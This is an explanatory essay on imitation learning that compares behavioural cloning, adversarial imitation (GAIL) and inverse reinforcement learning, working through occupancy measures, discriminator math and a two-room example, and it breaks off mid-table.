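# Adversarial imitation, behavioural cloning and the case for recovering an explicit reward

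## Learning from demonstrations: the setting and a small example

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The expert may be a person driving a car, or a slow planning program whose decisions engineers want a faster network to reproduce. The approach is appealing when people can show what they do far more easily than they can specify what they want. Writing out every step of walking or driving is nearly impossible. The usual substitute is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, but somebody has to write down the reward first. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even pushing a peg into a hole, using only camera pixels, requires a non-trivial reward. Similarly, according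 to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), particle accelerator operators' notion of a good beam rests on intuition they have gathered over decades.

### The decision problem

Most of this work models the problem as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, which holds everything relevant to the next choice, and the agent picks an action a. The dynamics, written P(s′|s,a), give the probability that this state and action lead to the next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of an agent trying to leave a patch of sand, which succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of such states and actions.

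A policy, π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state; the expert's policy is π_E. A reward r(s,a) is a number attached to taking an action in a state. (Some papers work with costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped.) An agent cares about the total over time, and the convention is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total, called the return, is

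r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The last piece of the frame is the occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits a state and takes an action there:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Suppose an agent starts in some state, has a probability of one half of returning two steps later, and does not visit it at any other time. With γ at 0.9, the expected number of discounted visits to the state is 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.405. If the agent takes a certain action there 60% of the time, that state-action pair has an occupancy of 0.6 × 1.405 = 0.843. Some authors multiply all occupancies by (1 − γ) so that in an unending task they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. This only rescales the numbers, so they may differ by that factor between papers. In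 *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) interpret occupancy as traffic. Without the discount, the occupancy of a turn at a junction multiplied by the number of travellers is the expected traffic making that turn.

Occupancy is useful because it determines expected return, which is the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same expected return under every reward function. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) also restates an earlier result that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for that state recovers the policy, at least in states the policy visits. But occupancy also depends on the dynamics, so locking a door in a building can change ρ even if the policy stays the same.

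### Three routes from the same recordings

Behavioural cloning uses only the recorded state-action pairs and trains a policy by supervised learning, treating the expert's action as the right answer in each state. Adversarial imitation also needs an environment in which the learner can act, and it trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations and either a model of the dynamics or samples from them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that reward function to compute a policy.

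Some of these labels describe the training procedure and others describe the output, so they overlap. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents AIRL, which trains a classifier much as Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, does, but structures it so that a reward can be recovered after training. It is safer to check what a method produces than to rely on its label.

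### Telling two sources apart

In the adversarial methods, a classifier called the discriminator outputs D, the probability that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. Santana notes that most modern implementations use this convention while the original GAIL paper uses the opposite one, which often causes sign errors when people read the two side by side.

Internally the network computes an unrestricted score x, which can be any number, and then squashes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

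D = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Solving for the score gives x = log D − log(1 − D), known as the logit, where log is the natural logarithm. The logit is zero when D is one half, positive when the discriminator gives "expert" the higher probability, and negative when it gives "learner" the higher probability.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer was. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log D for a sample from the expert and −log(1 − D) for one from the learner. The loss is near zero when an answer is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

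| D | Logit | Loss if the sample is the expert's | Loss if it is the learner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The middle row is a useful reference because it shows chance performance. A discriminator that outputs one half for every input has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whatever the data. Papers that add the expert and learner terms instead of averaging over samples report 1.386 at the same point. The table also shows why people often prefer to look at the logit, which changes much more than the probability near the ends of the range. When the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the logit rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

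### Choice with noise in it

Strict optimality is a poor model of real demonstrators, because a strictly optimal agent never takes the worse of two actions. A single slip by the expert would make the whole recording impossible under any reward that ranks the actions correctly. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning therefore uses a softer model, in which the agent values return and, to some degree, randomness in its choices.

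Entropy measures that randomness. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p, the same formula as in the log loss. An event with probability 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Entropy, H, is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. Santana's example has three outcomes. With probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the entropy is about 1.03; with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls to 0.64 because one outcome dominates. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, the same as the chance-level loss, because both equal −log 0.5.

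The soft agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + T × H(π(·|s)), where the temperature T sets how much a unit of entropy is worth in units of reward. Only the entropy of the agent's own choices counts. Gleave and Toyer explain that a bonus for the entropy of whole trajectories would also pay the agent for gambling on actions with uncertain outcomes. The solution is the soft-optimal policy:

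π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/T)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = T log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/T)

V is a softened maximum of Q over the available actions. In a task with a fixed end, we compute Q and V backwards from the last step, where Q is the reward.

The formula sets the odds of choosing one action over another. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent chooses it over the other by about 2.7 to 1 when T is 1, 7.4 to 1 when T is 0.5 and 1.6 to 1 when T is 2. As T approaches zero the agent becomes strictly optimal, and as T grows the choice approaches an even split. Only the ratio Q/T matters, so doubling every reward and the temperature together leaves behaviour unchanged. Tran and colleagues write μ for the temperature, while Gleave and Toyer,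 like Fu and colleagues, fix it at 1 and omit it.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls soft-optimality the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a short list of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two actions should depend only on the difference in their values, not on what other actions are available. This is reasonable for unrelated actions but not for near-duplicates. If two of three equally good options are really the same option under two names, the formula gives that option two thirds of the probability. Pitis accepts that the axiom fails for similar or correlated actions, and offers the result as guidance for designing agents, not as a description of people. For human demonstrations, soft-optimality is therefore a convenient and often useful modelling assumption, and any reward inferred with it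 depends on that assumption.

### Two rooms

A very small example is enough to compare the three approaches. It has one state and two actions. Going left always leads to room X, going right always leads to room Y, and the episode ends on arrival. The expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. Before training, the learner goes left 50% of the time.

We assume there are enough recordings to make sampling error negligible. Each episode lasts one step, so discounting has no effect, and the expert's occupancy measure is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The demonstrations contain four lefts for every right. They include the room each action led to, but no rewards.

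They also don't show where the 20% comes from. The expert might mildly prefer X and sometimes slip, or the recordings might pool several experts, most of whom want X while a minority want Y. Tran and colleagues note that entropy in a choice model can represent unobserved variation in what people value, limited precision, or a deliberate preference for variety, and that these readings imply different behaviour once something changes. The soft-optimal model fits the 80% under any of these readings, but a fit is almost guaranteed with only two actions. Pitis has to assume at least three actions because, with two, the central axiom holds trivially and many other formulas would work as well.

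### Explaining behaviour and being readable

People who argue for recovering a reward often say that it explains the expert. "Explains" can refer to at least two strengths, and a method can have either without the other.

The first is explanation, an account of what the behaviour is for that therefore predicts how it would change under different conditions. Tran and colleagues give the example of a commuter who bypasses a toll road. The commuter may dislike paying, have to drop a child at school by a fixed time, have no car available, or not know about the road. Other drivers may have congested the road, or the GPS record may have a gap in it. All six explanations fit the observed trip, and a sufficiently flexible reward can account for every one of them. They predict different behaviour if the toll is abolished, since a commuter who dislikes paying may switch routes and one with a school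 run probably will not. So matching observed trips, even trips held back from training, tests only prediction under present conditions. Tran and colleagues argue that testing whether a model has recovered what people want requires actual interventions or data for which the true reward is known.

The second virtue is readability. If a reward assigns a fixed amount per minute and a fixed amount per unit of money, a transport planner can read and dispute each term. A planner can't do this with a reward stored in the weights of a neural network, however well it forecasts the response to a toll. The two-term formula may be wrong despite being readable, because its price coefficient may include the effect of school deadlines.

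The literature tends to treat explaining an expert's behaviour and being interpretable as the same thing. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) contrast methods that learn "how" an expert acts with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover "why", and they credit the latter with deeper interpretability. That conclusion needs an argument, because a correct answer to "why" may come in a form nobody can read. Ho and Ermon use "explains" in an even weaker sense. When they write that a cost function "explains expert behavior", they mean roughly that the expert's behaviour is optimal under it, which is a weaker property than predicting what the expert would do elsewhere.

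The two-room expert's whole policy fits on one line, "left 80% of the time, right 20%". Anyone can read it and check it against the recordings, but it is not enough to predict what the expert would do if a builder swapped the corridors so that left led to room Y.

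## The case for copying actions, and what a copied policy leaves unexplained

Behavioural cloning searches for the policy that maximises

Σ log π(a|s)

summed over all recorded pairs of state and action. This is the log loss with its sign flipped. In the two-room example, a clone that goes left with probability p has an average loss of −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p). The loss is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.545 at p = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.500 at p = 0.8, so the clone settles on the expert's own 80/20 split. The formula contains no reward and no dynamics, and the rooms at the ends of the corridors don't appear in it either.

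### What cloning needs and where people use it

The main attraction of behavioural cloning is that it requires so little. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning still has to interact with the environment after inferring a reward. That takes a simulator, or a real machine on which mistakes are tolerable, and cloning needs neither. Cloning is also comparatively stable, because the recorded actions stay the same however the policy changes. In adversarial imitation, the classifier changes along with the policy, so the reward used to train the policy keeps changing too.

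Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that cloning also usually trains faster than reinforcement learning, and that it produces a compact network with a fixed prediction time. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparisons could not.

The largest application is probably in language models. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on example responses written by people or a stronger model. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as behavioural cloning with the log loss. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

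### Errors that carry forward

A clone trains on states the expert visited, but when it runs on its own, its actions determine which states it visits. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to deploying cloned policies with confidence. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that it can make the clone's shortfall grow with the square of the task's length.

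Suppose a clone has a one in a thousand chance of choosing a wrong action at each step along the expert's path, and that after its first mistake it is in unfamiliar states and gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about 5 mistakes on average, and over 200 steps about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

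Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a clone errs with probability ε on the expert's states, and each step costs at most 1, its extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε. In some tasks, the extra cost does grow this fast.

Their remedy, DAgger, needs an expert who stays available. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be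 as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

### How much the horizon matters

For over a decade this was the standard theoretical argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the apparent disadvantage came from the analysis. The older argument bounds the chance of a mistake at a single step, then multiplies it by the horizon (the number of steps) to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues treat each recorded run as one sample from a distribution over whole runs, which lets them bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run directly and removes one factor of the horizon.

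For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 500. This result leaves the T²ε bound correct for a given per-step error, but changes the estimate of how small that error becomes when the runs are long.

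The result requires the set of candidate policies to include the expert's own, an assumption called realizability. The learner must also use one policy, or one set of parameters, at every step. If it fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with the horizon, which reintroduces the factor that the result removed. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows under the bounds of Foster and colleagues.

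| Expert and learner | Total reward has a fixed cap | Up to 1 unit of reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | No growth with horizon | Linear |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | Linear | Quadratic |
| Random expert, shared parameters | No growth with horizon | Quadratic in the worst case |

The bottom row matters for human demonstrators, who rarely act the same way twice. But the quadratic growth there doesn't favour DAgger, because Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods have the same worst case. Growth becomes linear again if no single action can change the expert's expected return by much.

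Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so that realizability held. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled rewards to keep the expert's total constant. The clone's shortfall stayed roughly flat for the walker and shrank slightly in Beamrider. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with the horizon. They attribute this to the expert itself becoming more complex as the sequences get longer, and the expert network's weights support that explanation.

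Later work has mostly tested the conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the original model. After fine-tuning on the expert's outputs, the student matched the expert on an arithmetic puzzle and on mathematics problems. Letting the student generate its own answers for the expert to score brought no further improvement. When the expert was a much stronger model, the fine-tuned student fell well short of it on grade-school mathematics. They also prove that this weakness can appear in a one-step task, where an error cannot affect later steps. In such cases the problem is the student's limited capacity. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that limited capacity can bring back a horizon-sized factor in the worst case for any computationally efficient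 method.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, explain part of this gap. An expert may choose between equally good actions by some complicated habit. A clone has to learn that habit, but a learner that estimates each action's value can ignore it. They prove that such a learner can succeed if it can represent the expert's value function and query the expert in the states it reaches itself, but that recordings alone are not enough without further assumptions. In their experiments, the advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

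Continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques, are harder to copy because a clone can match a discrete choice exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and small disturbances die out on their own, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the horizon. On one such system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy. The theorem covers any method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, so it gives no reason to prefer a reward over a clone. It is also a worst case, since the walking figure had continuous actions and showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues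 find that committing to several actions at a time reduces the problem, as does a policy that can represent complicated distributions over actions. Demonstrations that cover a wider spread of states also help.

Long tasks are therefore a weaker objection to cloning than they seemed in 2010, at least when actions are discrete and the learner has enough capacity to represent the expert's policy.

### After the corridors change

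Even a perfect clone would not explain the expert's behaviour. It contains only P(action | state), with no goal or ranking of outcomes from which to work out what the expert would do under new dynamics.

If a builder swaps the corridors in the two-room example, the clone still goes left 80% of the time, so it now reaches Y in 80% of episodes instead of X. This is a failure if the expert was trying to reach X, but faithful copying if the expert simply likes turning left. The recordings cannot show which is true, because left and X always occurred together. The clone behaves as if the expert cared about turning left, although nobody chose that hypothesis or had evidence favouring it. Under a reward attached to the rooms, the expert would instead switch to the right.

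Better recordings can fix this failure. If they covered both layouts, and the state showed which one was in use, the clone would learn the appropriate split for each. But this would only make a longer list of what the expert does, and nobody could work out from that list what the expert would do if the builder locked the door to X.

### When extra information makes a clone worse

The door swap changes the world after training, but a clone can also go wrong in an unchanged world because it has learned to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives images of both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions well, even though the light is an effect of braking and not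 a cause.

Suppose a recorded drive has 100 steps, with one unbroken stretch of braking in the middle, and a dashboard light shows at each step whether the driver was braking one step earlier. A policy that copies the light is right on 98 of the 100 steps, missing only those where the driver starts and stops braking. On the road, the policy's own actions control the light. The light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light stays off. Masking the dashboard produces a better driver, even though it removes information, because the network then has to use the road.

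To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the input or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol. The tasks were driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network given the symbol had a lower prediction loss but a worse score.

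They also cite a result by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, where the extra input was the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the expert more accurately, drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence for the causal interpretation, because de Haan and colleagues added the misleading cue themselves. The driving result shows the same symptoms with an input that an engineer might reasonably include.

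These findings are compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The policy that relies on the brake light disagrees with the driver on only 2% of steps, but it does so in every drive that involves braking. Measuring disagreement over whole runs would therefore reveal a failure that the average over steps hides.

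De Haan and colleagues propose a repair that requires more than recordings. They train one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore, then identify the right choice either by asking the expert about selected states or by running the candidates and observing their total reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs were enough to identify the true causes. GAIL also overcame the problem on Hopper, after about 1,500 runs, but did no better than chance on the Atari games. The successful methods all acted in the environment or questioned the expert, which lets a learner see what happens when a cue and whatever usually accompanies it occur separately.

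Learning a reward does not remove the risk of causal confusion, though the problem is sometimes presented as a symptom of copying actions without the reasons for them. *CIVIL* (2025), for example, describes a robot that infers a cup's position from a nearby bowl, and concludes that the robot has learned what to do without understanding why. But the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's comparisons of behaviour also relied on the wrong features, even with large numbers of comparisons.

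### Reading a policy for reasons

One reply to the charge that cloning explains nothing is that people can read a sufficiently simple policy directly. A clone could be a short decision tree instead of a large neural network, with a rule such as "if the car ahead is closer than 20 metres, brake". This helps with safety, because an engineer who finds "if the brake light is on, brake" in the tree can reject it before the car reaches a road. An engineer can also use the tree to predict how the clone will respond to a different input. But the tree explains only the clone's choices, not the expert's. The 20-metre rule is equally consistent with a driver who fears a collision and one who fears a fine for tailgating, and the two may behave differently on a private track.

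Understanding larger policies requires studying their internals. De Haan and colleagues did a simple version of this in Pong by identifying which parts of the network's compressed picture of the screen their repaired policy relied on. They then replaced the other parts with random values and redrew the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place, while the digit showing the previous action changed. This is good evidence about what information the policy uses, but it doesn't show what the policy is for.

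Such research could in principle find more. If a network internally represented the outcomes of its actions and selected actions by ranking those outcomes, the ranking would be a reason in the relevant sense, and researchers could test it by changing the dynamics. The cloning loss allows this but does not require it. Ranking outcomes might be an efficient way for a network to predict many experts in many environments, but in the two-room example one stored number achieves the lowest possible loss, so there would be no ranking to find. Researchers would therefore have to show that a particular network contains such a ranking before the reply applied to it.

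A further reply is that imitation can separate the styles in mixed demonstrations. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy an extra input, a code drawn at random at the start of each run and then held fixed. A second network is trained to predict the code from the states and actions, and the policy is rewarded for making the code easy to predict, which pushes different codes towards recognisably different behaviour. In a test with three experts who each moved in a different circular pattern, a clone drifted off course and plain GAIL blended the patterns, while InfoGAIL assigned one code to each pattern. In a driving simulator, the codes also corresponded to different ways of driving.

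InfoGAIL builds on adversarial imitation, so it is at most a model for what a clone with codes might offer. Its codes are useful for finding out how many kinds of driver are in the data, or for choosing one kind to reproduce. But the designer fixes the number of codes in advance, and a person has to look at the resulting behaviour to decide what each one means. With two codes, the two-room recordings would probably divide into runs that go left and runs that go right. That division would look the same whether the people who turned right wanted room Y or wanted X and slipped, so the codes would sort the behaviour into types without giving the reason for each type.

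The strongest reply accepts that a clone doesn't explain the expert's actions, but holds that many users don't need an explanation. A company that replaces a slow planner with a fast network already knows what the planner optimises, because its engineers wrote the objective. Someone fine-tuning a language model to answer in a certain format can check the format. In these cases, recovering a reward would add a step that can go wrong, and the useful questions are the ones *Physical AI* recommends asking when imitation fails, such as whether the demonstrations cover the states the system encounters in use. This reply is right as long as the corridors stay where they are. If they move, the owner of a clone has to collect new demonstrations or guess whether the expert was trying to reach the room or make the turn.

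## The case for matching the expert without keeping a reward

A cloned policy has no guidance in states that the recordings don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better there, because the learner practises in the environment and the inferred reward ranks the actions in whatever state the learner reaches. But it takes a lot of computation. A classical algorithm guesses a reward, solves a whole reinforcement learning problem to get the behaviour that reward would produce, compares that behaviour with the expert's, adjusts the guess and repeats the process.

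Ho and Ermon questioned whether the reward is worth this effort. They use costs instead of rewards, and object that a cost function can account for the expert's behaviour but doesn't specify how the learner should act. The learner must still run reinforcement learning on it to obtain a policy. They add that researchers often judge inverse reinforcement learning algorithms by how well this final policy performs. If the policy is both the goal and the basis for evaluation, the cost is only an intermediate product, and it may be possible to skip it.

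Traffic simulation is one task where only the behaviour matters. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted simulated human drivers for testing autonomous cars. These drivers only have to change lanes and keep their distance as people do.

### How the cost drops out of the problem

The derivation starts from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the soft-optimal agent described earlier, with the temperature set to 1. It looks for the cost function c that maximises

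min over π of { E_π[c] − H(π) } − E_E[c] − ψ(c)

E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of a policy π, E_E[c] is the expert's expected discounted cost, and H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy's choices. The first term is the best result that any policy can achieve under c, counting entropy as a benefit. Subtracting the expert's cost favours cost functions that assign a low cost to the expert and a high cost to every alternative. The last term, ψ(c), is a regulariser, a penalty that the designer chooses to discourage some cost functions. Without one, a method that can pick any cost function will overfit a small set of recordings.

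Expected cost is the sum of occupancy times cost, so the two cost terms combine into one sum over state-action pairs, and the problem becomes

max over c, min over π of { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) × c − ψ(c) − H(π) }

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. Ho and Ermon then swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is legitimate here because the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and the expression is convex in the occupancy and concave in the cost. After the swap, the inner problem is to find the worst cost function for a given policy, and its value depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. Mathematicians call this value the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*:

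ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) × c − ψ(c) }

What remains is a problem about policies alone:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

Proposition 3.2 of "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" shows that running inverse reinforcement learning and then reinforcement learning on the result gives the same policy as making the learner's occupancy close to the expert's, with ψ* as the measure of closeness. The entropy term makes this policy unique. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, although the experiments use continuous ones.

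The role of the cost is clearest when ψ is constant and so penalises every cost function equally. The learner must then match the expert's occupancy exactly at every state-action pair, and the cost at each pair is the dual variable of that constraint. If the learner takes an action too often, the cost of that action rises until the excess disappears. In the two-room example, a soft-optimal learner goes left 80% of the time when the cost of going right is log 4, or 1.386, higher than the cost of going left. Classical algorithms search for these costs by solving the learner's whole problem again after each adjustment. Somebody who only wants the occupancies to match can discard the costs afterwards, though they might be worth keeping if the corridors are likely to change.

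### What a match guarantees

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy gets the same expected return as the expert under any reward, so there is no need to identify the expert's own reward. For near matches, *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives the standard bound when rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the normalised occupancies differ by a total of ε, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

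The corresponding bound for cloning is ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the average difference between the clone's action probabilities and the expert's in states the expert visits. With the same numbers, this bound is 100, which is almost no guarantee. But the comparison overstates matching's advantage, because a small error in occupancy is harder to achieve than a small error in actions on recorded states. Foster and colleagues' work also suggests that bounds of this older type make cloning look worse than it usually is.

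The guarantee also assumes that nobody in the environment reacts to the learner. Bergerault and colleagues describe a two-player game in which the learned policies match the experts' occupancy exactly, yet one player could gain almost the maximum possible by behaving differently. The change would lead to a state that the experts never visit, where matching doesn't constrain the other player's behaviour. A simulated driver trained by matching could have the same weakness if a new kind of car provoked situations missing from the recordings.

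### Choosing a measure of closeness

Exact matching is impractical with real recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, and an exact match would forbid the learner from visiting any of them. The designer therefore needs a ψ* that tolerates some mismatch. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of ψ* as the central one in imitation by occupancy matching.

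Older apprenticeship learning methods correspond to a ψ that is zero for weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features and infinite for every other cost. The learner then only has to do as well as the expert under costs of that form. This works with large neural-network policies, but the features have to capture whatever distinguishes the expert. If the only feature in the two-room example were episode length, every policy would match the expert, including one that always goes right.

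Ho and Ermon wanted to allow any cost function while keeping the problem tractable. Their regulariser, ψ_GA, requires the cost to be negative everywhere and averages the following penalty over the expert's state-action pairs:

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ)

The formula looks arbitrary until we write the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. The penalty then becomes −log(1 − D) − log D. Substituting both expressions into the definition of ψ* gives

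Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) × log(1 − D) + Σ ρ_E × [log(1 − D) + log D]

The two terms containing ρ_E × log(1 − D) cancel, leaving

Σ ρ_E × log D + Σ ρ_π × log(1 − D)

This is the negative of a discriminator's log loss. Finding the worst cost function for the current policy is therefore the same as training the best possible classifier to tell the expert from the learner. Engineers already knew how to train neural networks as classifiers.

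### The training loop

The resulting game closely resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) for producing data such as images. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples. A second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. The two are trained against each other, and the paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In imitation learning, the policy replaces the generator and state-action pairs replace images.

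GAIL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise the average of log D on the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), and estimate the value of each action from the discounted rewards that followed it.
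4. Adjust the policy so that it takes high-value actions more often, then return to the first step.

The reward in the third step is −log(1 − D), the negative of the cost. It is close to zero when the discriminator confidently identifies the learner, 0.693 when D is one half, and large when the discriminator misclassifies the learner as the expert.

GAIL differs from a GAN in the last step. A GAN's designers can compute how a small change in the image generator's weights would alter the discriminator's output, and can improve the generator from those gradients alone. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, GAIL treats the environment as a black box that can't be differentiated through, so the learner has to try actions and see how they score. Estimates from trial and error are noisy, so Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits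 how far the policy can move in one update.

The third step helps with the compounding errors of cloning. Suppose a simulated car drifts towards the edge of its lane, where the expert never drove. Under GAIL, positions near the edge receive little reward because the discriminator easily classifies them as the learner's, while steering back leads to positions that receive more. Since the value of an action includes later rewards, the learner can discover the correction without seeing the expert make it.

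### The best possible discriminator

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator has a simple formula. At any one state-action pair, it has to choose D to maximise

ρ_E × log D + ρ_π × log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The best discriminator's output is therefore the expert's share of the visits to that pair. Its logit is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the log of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. Because this logit depends on the learner as much as on the expert, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, insists that GAIL is not an algorithm for recovering rewards.

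With D* in place, the discriminator's score measures how different the two occupancies are. Goodfellow and colleagues show that it equals

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(ρ_E, ρ_π)

To compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), we average the two distributions to get m, then take the mean of their Kullback-Leibler divergences from m. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution p from m is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. (Ho and Ermon add the two terms without halving them, so their divergence is twice as large.) The JSD is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The learner, which tries to minimise the score, can therefore reach the minimum of −log 4 only by matching the expert. Then ρ_E and ρ_π are equal, and D* is one half at every pair that either of them visits.

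The table shows the process in numbers for the two-room example, where the expert goes left 80% of the time. Each row assumes the best discriminator for that row's policy.

| Learner's left/right split | D for left | D for right | Logit for left | Logit for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.956 | 0.336 |
| 80/20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
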